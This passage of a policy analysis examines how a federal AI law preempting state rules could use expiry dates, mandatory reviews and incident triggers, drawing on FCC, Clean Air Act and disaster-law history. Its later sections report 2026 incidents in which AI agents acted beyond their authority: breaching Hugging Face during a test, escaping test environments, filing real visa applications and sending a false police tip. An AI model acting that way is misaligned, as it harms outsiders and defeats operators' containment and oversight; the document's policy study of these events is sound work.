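An expiry date strengthens lawmakers' bargaining position only if they are prepared to let the law lapse. After Oxley's promise in May 2003, the industry knew that the House would not let the ban end, which must have reduced the concessions it had to make. By contrast, enough members of Congress were prepared to let section 702 lapse that its supporters had to offer new limits on FBI searches, and even those were not enough.

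Consumer advocates' allies in Congress gave up the expiry date in 2003, although renewing preemption for another seven years would have given them a second chance to negotiate. Part of the reason is that a permanent ban can win larger concessions. If the developer in the example discounts future savings at 10 percent a year, a three-year ban is worth about $100 million to it today and a permanent one $400 million. Legislators who want concessions now will always be tempted to offer a permanent ban, but they do so before they know which protections they will need. The 2003 act, for example, restricted the medical information in credit reports but did not keep medical debts off them, and the states that have since tried to keep them off may lack the power.

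A statute can make a permanent ban harder to get, though no Congress can bind the next one. It could provide that any renewal of the ban lasts no longer than a fixed term unless the new law expressly says otherwise. Lobbyists could still get a permanent ban, but they would have to ask for it openly. The statute could also require the Under Secretary to report publicly, a year before each expiry date, on what the states would have regulated without the ban.

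### Planning for a date everyone knows

Industry objects that companies cannot plan around a law that may expire. Lenders made this argument in 2003. At TransUnion's symposium, one speaker said that if preemption ended, two credit union members with identical records in Pennsylvania and New Jersey could get different offers. Mortgage lenders warned Congress that credit would become tighter and more expensive, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Industry, Consumer Groups Clash Over Extension of FCRA Provisions* (2003).

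The lenders' own success is good evidence against this argument. At the same hearing where he promised to renew the act, Oxley boasted that the number of low-income households with credit cards had nearly tripled in a decade. Stricter state laws were not banned for the first part of that decade, and for the rest the ban had an expiry date. Lenders were evidently able to invest without a permanent ban. Internet providers also built national broadband networks while the ban on access taxes was temporary.

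Companies also know an expiry date years ahead, whereas a court ruling or a new administration can change their obligations in a week, as Anthropic found when the export controls arrived in June. After a federal ban ends, a state legislature still has to pass a law, and Congress could require a year's notice before that law applied to anyone.

The objection is much stronger against short terms. The internet tax extensions of 2014 and 2015 gave companies no certainty and Congress no time for review. The right length for AI is a matter of judgment. Developers may plan data centers five or more years ahead, but they revise their safety practices far more often, and a ban on state disclosure and audit rules affects those practices much more than it affects data center plans. Three or four years would probably be enough for a company to recover the cost of a reporting system. It would also give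 Congress at least two years of audits to read before voting, if the audits began on time.

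## Mandatory reviews at the FCC and under the Regulatory Flexibility Act

A mandatory review puts the duty to act on an agency rather than on Congress, as an expiry date does, and the agency's rules normally stay in force if it is late. The FRONTIER Act would rely on reviews to update its safety framework requirements and its thresholds. Congress has ordered many such reviews since the 1970s. Two with long records are the Federal Communications Commission's review of its media ownership limits and the review of rules affecting small businesses, which the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires of almost every agency.

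The mandatory reviews at the FCC and under the Regulatory Flexibility Act show whether agencies finish the reviews Congress orders, whether the reviews change anything, and what a court can do about a late one. They can't show how an agency behaves when its delay also holds back the states, because neither involves preemption. States don't license radio or television stations, and the Regulatory Flexibility Act deals only with federal rules, so no state gained or lost power when an agency was late.

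### The FCC's review of media ownership

The FCC limits how many broadcast stations one company may own. Congress relaxed several of these limits in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and section 202(h) of the Act told the FCC to review its ownership rules every two years. A 2004 spending law changed the interval to four years. As the Eighth Circuit explained in *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC* (July 2025), the FCC must determine whether each rule is "necessary in the public interest as the result of competition" and "repeal or modify" any rule that it finds is no longer in the public interest. The Supreme Court has said the process ensures that the rules "do not remain in place simply through inertia". Critics of a federal AI ceiling worry that it could remain in place for that reason.

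The table leaves out a minor review in 2000.

| Review | FCC's decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2000 | The D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's reasons for keeping two rules (2002) |
| 2002 | June 2003 | The Third Circuit sent most of the changes back (2004) |
| 2006 | December 2007 | The Third Circuit sent part of the decision back (2011) |
| 2010 and 2014 | August 2016, together | The FCC loosened the rules in 2017, the Third Circuit threw that out in 2019, and the Supreme Court reversed the Third Circuit in 2021 |
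| 2018 | December 2023 | The Eighth Circuit struck down two parts (2025) |
| 2022 | Vote scheduled for December 17, 2026 | |

The early reviews roughly kept to schedule. After 2007 the FCC completed no review for nearly a decade, and its 2016 order made only slight changes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Contested FCC Media Ownership Order Leaves Rules Largely Unchanged* (2016). The 2018 review took five years. The 2022 review will have taken four if the FCC votes as planned, and the next review will be due by then.

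Litigation caused some of this. The Prometheus Radio Project, a Philadelphia group that supports community radio, challenged the FCC's attempts to loosen the rules, and the cases named after it lasted from 2003 to 2021. The FCC responded to the Third Circuit's first ruling by folding the disputed issues into its 2006 review (Congressional Research Service, 2010). When the court sent that review back too, the remaining issues went into the 2010 review, which the FCC then folded into the 2014 one (CommLawBlog, *The Quad Pulls a Sisyphus Again*, 2016).

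The FCC's 1975 rule barring a company from owning a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area shows the harm this did. In its 2002 review, the FCC concluded that a complete ban no longer served the public interest. The Third Circuit accepted that finding but rejected the replacement rule. The ban was still in force in 2016, as the law firm Wiley complained in *Third Circuit Vacates Joint Sales Agreement Attribution Rule* (2016). The FCC repealed it in 2017, but the Third Circuit revived it in 2019 because the FCC had not properly considered the effect on ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FCC in April 2021. The review took about a year to identify the rule as outdated, but its repeal was not settled for another eighteen years.

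### How the wording favors deregulation

Section 202(h) has the FCC consider only whether a rule is still needed, and it names competition as the reason a rule might not be. In a neutral review, the agency would consider whether the rule still achieves its purpose, and could strengthen or relax it.

The FCC long believed that it could use the review to tighten a rule. In 2023 it reaffirmed that it could make the rules "more or less stringent", according to the FCC's *2022 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2025), the notice for the current review. It then tried to close a loophole in the rule against owning two of the four top-rated television stations in a market. The rule already barred a company from getting around this limit by buying another station's affiliation with a network such as CBS. But some owners bought the affiliation and aired the network's programs on a low-power station or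 a secondary digital channel, which the rule did not count. The FCC extended the rule to cover both.

The Eighth Circuit struck the extension down. It read section 202(h) as requiring the FCC to decide first whether a rule is still necessary. If it is, the FCC has no further power under that section. The FCC may repeal or modify only a rule it has found to be no longer in the public interest, and the judges thought it would be irrational to tighten such a rule. They also read "modify" narrowly because it appears next to "repeal", so that it allows the FCC to loosen a rule but not to tighten it.

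The Third Circuit took a different view in 2004, when it refused to treat section 202(h) as a "one-way ratchet", and the Eighth Circuit acknowledged the tension with its own decision. The Eighth Circuit also left open whether the FCC could have closed the loophole under its other powers. But for now the FCC has lost its attempt to use a mandatory review to fix a gap in its rules, because Congress wrote the review duty with deregulation in mind.

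In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit read the FDA's power to "adjust" cigarette warnings just as narrowly. In both cases the agency relied on a broad verb, and the court used the surrounding words to limit it. The wording of the FRONTIER Act's yearly review is safer, but its threshold review leans the same way as section 202(h), and more explicitly. If Congress wants a review to work in both directions, it should say that the agency may strengthen, relax or keep the rule.

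### Keeping a rule on old evidence

One strength of Section 202(h), which most review duties lack, is that a court can strike down an ownership rule the FCC has kept without good evidence. The Eighth Circuit held that the FCC need not offer new justifications every four years, but must support the ones it gives.

The ban on owning two of the top four stations failed that test. The FCC argued that those four were the most likely to produce local news, but its only source on the point was a 2003 report of its own, which cited an even older study. It also argued that a merger between two top-four stations would often create a dominant company. Broadcasters had listed more than 50 markets where the leading station had a bigger share than the third- and fourth-ranked stations combined, and the FCC had no answer. The court gave the agency 90 days to find support in the existing record.

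The same test would be useful for federal AI rules, since an Under Secretary could not defend requirements in 2031 with evidence from 2027. But the remedy would be dangerous under a ceiling. Striking down the rule gave broadcasters what they wanted. If a court struck down an outdated safety framework requirement while section 9 still barred states from writing their own, the public would have neither a federal requirement nor a state one. Coverage-triggered preemption, as in the railroad law, would avoid this.

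### New commissioners and new answers

The FCC's conclusions have depended heavily on who ran it. In 2016, under Chairman Tom Wheeler, it kept nearly all the limits. In 2017, under a new chairman, it reopened the same review and loosened them. In 2023, under Democratic leadership, it changed "almost nothing", in the Eighth Circuit's words. On November 24, 2026, under Chairman Brendan Carr, the FCC published a draft order that would turn the numerical caps on local stations into "baselines", which companies could exceed with case-by-case approval, according to The Legal 500's *FCC To Consider Ending Bright-Line Local Ownership Restrictions* (2026).

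The last two decisions both depended on whether streaming services compete with broadcasters. Broadcasters had told the FCC that the share of people aged 12 and over who listen to online audio every month rose from 5 percent in 2000 to 75 percent in 2023. The FCC decided in 2023 that streaming was not a substitute, partly because broadcast radio is free and works without an internet connection. Three years later, its draft treats streaming as part of the same market. Online listening was already common by 2023, so changes in the market are unlikely to explain the reversal.

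Carr says the ownership rules have been "stuck in the past", according to TheWrap's *FCC Sets December Vote to Update Ownership Rules*. He has a point about radio, since Congress set the current limits, which reach eight stations in the largest markets, in 1996, and the FCC has left them unchanged through several reviews. Opponents of the draft, including the consumer group Public Knowledge, blame past mergers for newsroom closures and fewer local reporters, according to TV Technology's *FCC Outlines 'More Flexible Approach' in Approving Broadcast Ownership Transactions*. The two sides disagree about what the rules are for, and a better review procedure would not settle that.

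The FCC also didn't need a mandatory review to make its biggest change this year. In August it voted to repeal the rule that stopped one company from owning television stations that together reached more than 39 percent of the national audience. The final rule came from a separate proceeding (Federal Register, 2026), because Congress had removed the national cap from the four-year reviews in 2004. An agency that wants to change a rule can usually find a way, so a mandatory review matters more when the agency would prefer to leave the rule alone. In those cases, section 202(h) has rarely led the FCC to change a rule without a court's intervention.

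### The ten-year review of small-business rules

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 covers far more rules. Section 610 requires each agency to review, within ten years of issuing it, any rule that has a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses, small nonprofits or small local governments. The agency must consider complaints about the rule, its overlap with other rules and, most important for an AI agency, how much technology and economic conditions have changed.

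Section 610 also tilts toward lighter regulation. Agencies review a rule to decide whether to keep, amend or rescind it so as to minimize its burden on small organizations, within the goals of the law behind it. An agency that found the rule too weak would have to strengthen it under some other authority.

Agencies decide for themselves which rules have a significant effect on small organizations, which makes compliance hard to measure. In 2000 GAO, the congressional auditor, reported on four EPA offices before and after a 1996 law let small businesses sue to enforce much of the Act. The offices certified that 78 percent of their substantive proposed rules would have no significant effect in the two and a half years before the law took effect, and 96 percent in the two and a half years after. Two offices certified all 47 of their proposals in the later period. EPA officials attributed the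 rise to a change in the agency's guidance. An agency that certifies a rule this way generally treats it as exempt from the ten-year review too.

Michael See concluded in *Willful Blindness* (Fordham Urban Law Journal, 2006) that many agencies were not doing the reviews at all. Nobody seems to have produced a reliable government-wide compliance rate, because that would require a complete list of the rules due for review, and agencies disagree about which rules belong on it.

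In 2007, GAO used agency records and interviews to examine reviews of all kinds at nine agencies, and counted more than 1,300 between 2001 and 2006. Reviews that Congress required most often led to no change in the rule, while those that agencies chose to do were more likely to lead to action. In 2014, GAO examined 246 reviews completed under an executive order from President Obama that let agencies choose which rules to review, and found that more than 90 percent led to changes.

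The comparison suggests that the legal duty to review adds little motivation of its own. The Energy Department's six-year appliance reviews fit this pattern, since the department fell behind and caught up only under pressure from lawsuits. But the figures do not prove that mandatory reviews are useless. When agencies choose what to review, they naturally choose rules they already want to change, which partly explains the 90 percent figure. Mandatory reviews also cover rules that are working well, where "no change" is the right answer.

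The Department of Health and Human Services once tried to ensure that the reviews required by section 610 took place. Its 2020 proposal cited a computer analysis showing that 85 percent of the department's regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. In January 2021, on the last full day of the first Trump administration, it published a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless the department reviewed them on time, generally every ten years. Santa Clara County in California and several health groups sued, arguing that essential protections could disappear because officials were too busy to review them. The Biden administration postponed the rule and withdrew it in 2022, before any regulation had expired.

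The objection would apply more strongly to AI rules under a ceiling, unless a missed review ended the ban on state laws but left the federal requirements in place.

### Air quality standards and their deadlines

The Clean Air Act has a better record. Since 1977 it has required the EPA to review its national limits on common air pollutants, such as lead, ozone and fine particles, every five years. The EPA must set limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and in 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that it may not consider the cost of meeting them. The agency can tighten or loosen a limit. A committee of seven outside scientists reviews the evidence and publishes its advice, and the EPA must explain any departure from that advice.

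The EPA has rarely finished its reviews on time. The difference is that any person can sue the agency for missing a deadline, after giving 60 days' notice. One such suit led the EPA to tighten its lead limit, which it had first set in 1978 and studied again in the 1980s without making a decision. The Missouri Coalition for the Environment and a couple who had lived near a lead smelter in Herculaneum, Missouri, sued in 2004, and a federal judge ordered the EPA to finish its review by the autumn of 2008. The agency found more than 6,000 studies published since 1990 and cut the limit to a tenth of its old level.

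The EPA based the size of the cut on the science, but the lawsuit probably determined when it happened. With no enforceable deadline, the EPA had left the limit unchanged for thirty years. The delay did harm, though states could adopt stricter limits in the meantime.

A timely review can still reach an answer that the next administration rejects, as happened with the EPA's annual limit on fine particles. The EPA decided to keep the limit in December 2020. The Biden administration reconsidered and cut it by a quarter in February 2024. In November 2025, under President Trump again, the agency asked a federal appeals court to throw out the new limit.

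### What a lawsuit over a late review can achieve

In 1989 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided the leading Clean Air Act case on what judges can order. It held that the EPA had to decide formally whether to revise its sulfur dioxide limits, but that judges could not order it to revise them. In 1996 the EPA decided to leave the health limits unchanged. Another court later found its explanation for that decision inadequate, and the EPA did not tighten the limits until 2010.

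Agencies are harder to sue over delays when the statute has no citizen-suit clause. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can compel an action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", but judges weigh the agency's other priorities and often give it more time. In 2016 several broadcasters asked the Third Circuit to strike down all the FCC's ownership rules because the reviews were so late. The judges were frustrated, but they refused to do that or to set a timetable. They relied instead on a promise by the FCC's lawyer that a draft would reach the commissioners by June 30. They warned that their decision was not "a green light for further agency delay".

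The National Association of Broadcasters (2023), the industry's trade group, had more success in the D.C. Circuit, which it petitioned in April 2023 to order the FCC to complete its 2018 review within 90 days. The FCC called such an order a "drastic" remedy, suitable only for extraordinary cases, in its *Opposition of Federal Communications Commission to Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2023). In September the court gave the FCC until December 27 to finish the review or explain why the court should not grant the petition. The Broadcast Law Blog (2023) noted that even a final order could not have dictated what the FCC decided.

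Although the FCC finished its review in the last week of December, the deadline may not have been the reason. Cheryl Leanza, a lawyer for the United Church of Christ's media justice ministry and a frequent critic of the trade group, said that "this was probably already the timetable", according to Communications Litigation Today's *D.C. Circuit's Show Cause Order on FCC Not Seen Changing QR Timetable* (2023). Broadcasters disliked the result, which kept nearly every limit and tightened one. But the petition still helped them, because they could challenge the FCC's reasons only after it had made a decision, and they then won part of their case in the Eighth Circuit.

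A suit of this kind would work poorly for the FRONTIER Act's yearly review. The lead case took four years from complaint to new limit, and the broadcasters waited more than four years before they filed. An Under Secretary who skipped the 2028 review might face a court order in 2029 or 2030, when the next review was already due. A longer interval with a published decision and reasons would give opponents something to challenge in court. Two years would be about the shortest interval that makes sense for that purpose, although the technology might change several times between reviews.

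It is also unclear who could sue. Broadcasters could point to station purchases that the old rules blocked, and the Missouri couple could point to the lead in the air they breathed. A company that found the federal AI rules too strict would have an equally concrete complaint. Someone who feared the rules were too weak to prevent a catastrophe would struggle to show the specific, imminent injury that federal courts require, so lawsuits over late reviews would tend to favor industry.

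States would be better placed to sue, because a late federal review would prolong a ban on their own laws. Congress could give state attorneys general an express right to sue the Under Secretary over a missed review, with a short deadline for the court to rule. The July bill would already let them sue companies, so Congress would only need to extend that right to suits against the agency.

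## Accidents as triggers for new safety rules

Expiry dates and mandatory reviews take effect on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Many American safety laws, by contrast, were passed in response to disasters. An AI statute could use the same trigger by requiring officials to reconsider a rule after a serious incident. Past accidents help show when this would work, because some led to new laws within weeks and others never did.

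### Four disasters

In the autumn of 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a toxic solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No federal law at the time required a company to test a drug before selling it. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", a term for medicines that contain alcohol, when it contained no alcohol.

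Congress had been arguing since 1933 over a bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, less than nine months after the first deaths came to light. The act required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, a requirement that was not in the drafts written before the disaster.

Congress moved even faster in 2008. On September 12, a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been texting. Both chambers had already passed versions of a rail safety bill, and President Bush signed the final one 34 days after the crash. It required main lines that carry passengers or the most dangerous chemicals to have systems that automatically stop a train before a collision. Safety investigators had recommended such systems for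 decades. The law set a deadline of the end of 2015, but Congress postponed it that autumn, and the railroads did not finish installing the systems until December 2020.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people after flight-control software pushed the planes' noses down. Three weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law pushing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to hand more certification work to manufacturers. No bill to reverse this was ready, and Congress did not pass a new law until December 2020. That law gave the FAA more control over the company employees who certify planes on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

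In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train carrying vinyl chloride derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Nobody died, but about 2,000 people had to leave their homes, and officials burned the chemical in the open air. Within a month, Ohio's two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill that would have required two-person crews, more detectors for overheated wheel bearings and larger fines. A Senate committee approved it in May 2023, but it never got a floor vote.

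| Accident | Deaths | Time to a federal law | Was a bill ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 | Under 9 months | Yes, but without the safety requirement |
| Chatsworth, 2008 | 25 | 34 days | Yes, both chambers had passed versions |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | 26 months after the first crash | No |
| East Palestine, 2023 | None | No law | No |

The number of deaths doesn't explain which accidents led to laws fastest. The MAX crashes killed by far the most people and took the longest of the three to produce a law, though it may also have mattered that they happened abroad. Whether a bill was ready fits the order better. The January 2025 collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport, which killed 67 people, also fits. Congressional leaders reached only an agreement in principle on civil aviation measures in November 2026,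 nearly 22 months later, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026).

Within two months of the East Palestine derailment, and without waiting for Congress, Ohio passed a law requiring two-person train crews. It could do this because the federal crew rule was still a year away. A federal ceiling that took effect at signing would have blocked the state law.

### Why some accidents change the law

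The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such accidents "focusing events", meaning sudden, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. These events draw attention, but people who already know what they want have to use it. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A community of scientists and engineers was ready to use each earthquake to argue for better preparation. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so the hearings after them dealt mostly with relief for the victims.

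The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 led Congress to settle a dispute over preemption. Bills on oil spill liability had failed for more than a decade, largely because Congress could not agree on whether federal law should override stricter state laws. The spill killed nobody, but it strengthened the opponents of preemption, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made federal law a floor by letting states impose additional liability.

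*Policy Shock* (2017), a collection edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear and colleagues, covers a wider range of crises, with case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Governments sometimes tightened rules, sometimes reorganized the regulator and sometimes changed little, even after the same event. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, Germany decided to close its reactors, while France kept relying on nuclear power. The editors favor investing in good investigations, because the first explanation of a disaster is often incomplete and politicians may base laws on it.

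A limitation of this research for designing a trigger is that scholars study prominent accidents, so they see fewer of the events that could have drawn attention but did not. The research still suggests that an unplanned response is unreliable, which is the main argument for writing the response into law beforehand.

### Reopeners in pollution law

Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic sites, uses reopeners in its settlements. A company that agrees to a cleanup usually gets a promise that the government will not sue it again over the site. Since 1986, the law has generally required that promise to exclude conditions unknown when the EPA certified the cleanup as complete. The standard settlement also lets the EPA reopen the case if new information shows that the cleanup does not protect people.

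The EPA appears to have used these clauses rarely, although nobody seems to publish a count. To use one, the agency has to show that the problem is new, and then negotiate or go to court again.

The 1991 settlement over the *Exxon Valdez* spill shows how hard it can be to use a clause triggered by unforeseen harm. Exxon agreed to pay $900 million, and the federal and Alaskan governments could claim up to $100 million more for damage that nobody could have anticipated. In 2006 they asked for $92 million to deal with oil still under the beaches, but they dropped the claim in 2015 without collecting anything. The two sides could dispute what experts had foreseen in 1991, and the clause set no deadline for resolving the dispute.

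Permits to discharge pollution into rivers and lakes also have reopeners, which let regulators change a permit early if new information or a new standard justifies it. Permits last no more than five years, and regulators have little reason to do the work twice, so they usually wait for the renewal. Renewals also run late, and an old permit normally stays in force while the regulator considers the company's application.

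The Endangered Species Act's regulations are stricter. Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials about projects that might harm a protected species, and they must reopen the consultation after certain events, such as a project killing more animals than expected. Citizens can sue to enforce this duty. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit held that the Forest Service had to consult again after officials extended the lynx's protected habitat into national forests. Congress then restricted the duty for some forest plans, partly because it feared that new consultations would delay other work.

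The Superfund and permit clauses allow an official to reopen a decision, while the species rule requires it. An AI law would probably need a requirement, because an Under Secretary who had defended a rule for years would be reluctant to reopen it.

### The AI incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test that prompted models to attack computer systems and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

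Two days later, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. The breach gave sponsors an argument for the FRONTIER Act but can't have produced it, because they had spent seven weeks reworking the June draft. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a cosponsor, called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

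In August, another cosponsor, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, tried to add requirements on containing models during testing and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The committee did not take it up. Saxena found that by mid-September, 11 other AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

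OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported roughly 30 cases between July and October in which agents took unauthorized actions during training or testing, and about half affected someone outside the company. These figures come from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at a security company, who puts the true number above 80. His company has a commercial interest in the problem, so the higher figure needs some caution.

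Some developers paused training while they tightened their controls. Anthropic later delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). No law required these pauses, and each company decided when to end its own.

The incidents also changed what outside groups asked of Congress. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organizations in asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government, independent audits and a federal floor. Their letter cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" (ARI, 2026).

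In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. It was supposed to fill out a practice form, but that form failed to load and the model found the real one. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for preventing and handling incidents. The practices include notifying the government, but they are voluntary.

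California went further on November 18, when a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened in September issued its recommendations. They included wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Section 9 of the July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have blocked the reporting and testing measures if it had been in force. These are only recommendations, but they came 120 days after the Hugging Face disclosure.

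The next day Trahan published her rewrite, with its floor and wider incident reporting. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a separate bipartisan bill that includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, targeted emergency powers and a floor. Beyer gave "recent AI incidents" as one of his reasons (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

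It is hard to say how much of the November activity came from the incidents, because Democrats had won both chambers two weeks earlier. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, but the question did not separate concerns about safety from concerns about electricity bills. The incidents also prompted inquiries, and Democrats plan to examine how companies disclose them. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members, intends to assess the causes of future incidents for Congress.

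By the start of December, the summer's incidents had produced several bills and a voluntary federal guide, but no federal law. Older accidents suggest that Congress could still pass a law or let the bills stall. It has bills ready, as it did before the Chatsworth rail collision. But nobody is known to have died, the industry is organized, and the parties disagree on preemption, which looks more like the situation after the East Palestine derailment.

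### Defining the event

A trigger has to identify an event precisely enough that people can agree it happened. The 2026 proposals and guidance do this in different ways, and the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications are useful tests of them.

| Definition | Main limits | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Critical safety incident" in the July FRONTIER Act | Frontier models only | Probably covered, as a loss of control | Unclear |
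| Covered incident in the AI Kill Switch Act | Systems offered to others, and only outside structured testing | Not covered | Not covered |
| "Control incident" in the federal practices | The agent's action must be uninstructed and significant | Probably covered | Probably covered |

The Kill Switch Act would not cover the breach its sponsors had just read about, because that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The exclusion is sensible because a company that deliberately provokes a model in a sealed test should not have to report every time it succeeds, but it should end when the model gets out of the test. Similarly, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which groups frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation, deals with incidents after deployment, but many of this year's incidents happened before deployment.

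NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) counts an event as an incident even if it affects no one outside the company. It excludes actions that an attacker induced, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. That distinction helps engineers find causes, but it would be a poor basis for triggering new safety rules, because the rules would need just as much attention if attackers could easily turn an agent against its operator.

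Three of the four kinds of incident in the FRONTIER Act's definition require no harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. This is an advantage because a warning can reopen a rule before anyone is hurt. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* likewise defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not.

About 15 of the cases disclosed from July to October affected outsiders, or roughly one a week. If each one started a separate review, the Under Secretary would have little time for anything else. Congress could have each review cover every incident reported before that review closed, and let only two kinds of incident trigger a new one: those that reached an outside system and those that repeated a failure an earlier review was supposed to fix. Companies would still have to report the rest, because patterns among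 small failures are often the best warning of a large one.

### Getting the report

Most reporting deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident, but this year the longest delays came before discovery. One of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and the company did not notice for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of a government health portal 84 days after it happened. A 72-hour deadline that ran from discovery would not have shortened the first delay. The law would need to require companies to monitor their agents and keep logs that the agents can't alter, both of which are now voluntary under the federal practices.

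Victims could also report incidents. If about half of the incidents affected an outside organization, some of those organizations would have their own evidence, and their reports could start the clock even if the developer reported nothing. The police in Philadelphia had the false tip from the first day, but they had no way to know that a machine had sent it.

### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

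A developer should not decide whether its own incident counts. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on outside assessors, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But very large developers choose and pay their assessors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

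Transportation offers a better model. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but writes no safety rules, so it has no rules of its own to defend. The Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. That duty is useful, but the answer also needs to carry a consequence, because an agency can say no. The board spent decades asking for automatic train control before the Chatsworth train collision.

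The American AI Security Act, a bill from November, would have the NSA review powerful models before release, within 30 days plus a possible 30-day extension. If the government is late, the company may release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could likewise start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress required FDA approval before any new drug could be sold.

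A default in favor of release keeps a slow agency from blocking a company, but the default for a trigger meant to update a ceiling should protect the states. If the Under Secretary missed the deadline, the ban on state laws would end for the kind of danger the incident had exposed, and the federal requirements would continue.

If such a law had covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had to file a report by July 24, three days after its public disclosure. An independent board with 60 days to investigate would have published its findings by September 22. An Under Secretary would then have had 120 days, until January 20, 2027, to strengthen the rule or explain in detail why it was adequate. If the federal government had not responded by then, California could have acted on the board's recommendations. These time limits are hypothetical, but each date follows from the last without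 anyone having to declare the agency late. The need for such a declaration held up state toilet standards for nine years.

A weak explanation should not settle the matter, so states would need a right to challenge it in court. The review would also need to be able to cover models below the compute threshold, which the July bill would not let the Under Secretary lower.

### Fighting the last accident

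Critics say that rules written after a disaster are too narrowly tailored to it. The record partly supports them. The train control that Congress required after Chatsworth prevents collisions, but it can't detect an overheated wheel bearing, which caused the East Palestine derailment. The law that followed the MAX crashes focused on how the FAA certifies designs, but a manufacturing failure caused a panel to blow out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Boeing workers had left out the bolts that hold the panel in place.

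The 1938 drug law avoided this problem by making companies show that every new drug was safe, instead of banning one solvent. A review after an AI incident could be similarly broad if the law required the Under Secretary to consider whether the whole rule still dealt with the dangers of current models, not only whether it would have prevented that incident. A containment requirement like Subramanyam's would address this summer's failures, but it would do nothing about a model that gave a user dangerous advice as its operator had set it up to do.

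Even a broadly defined accident trigger can't help when there is no warning. AI agents have escaped their test environments many times with modest consequences, so a trigger could work well for that risk. But if an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, there might be no visible incident until people were dying. Rules on that danger need a review date that does not depend on an accident.

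### The incentive to hide

A trigger may also make companies less candid about incidents. Hoefer points out that a good incident report states what failed, when the company learned of it and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. If an incident could end the whole industry's protection from state law, companies would have another reason to describe a failure as minor.

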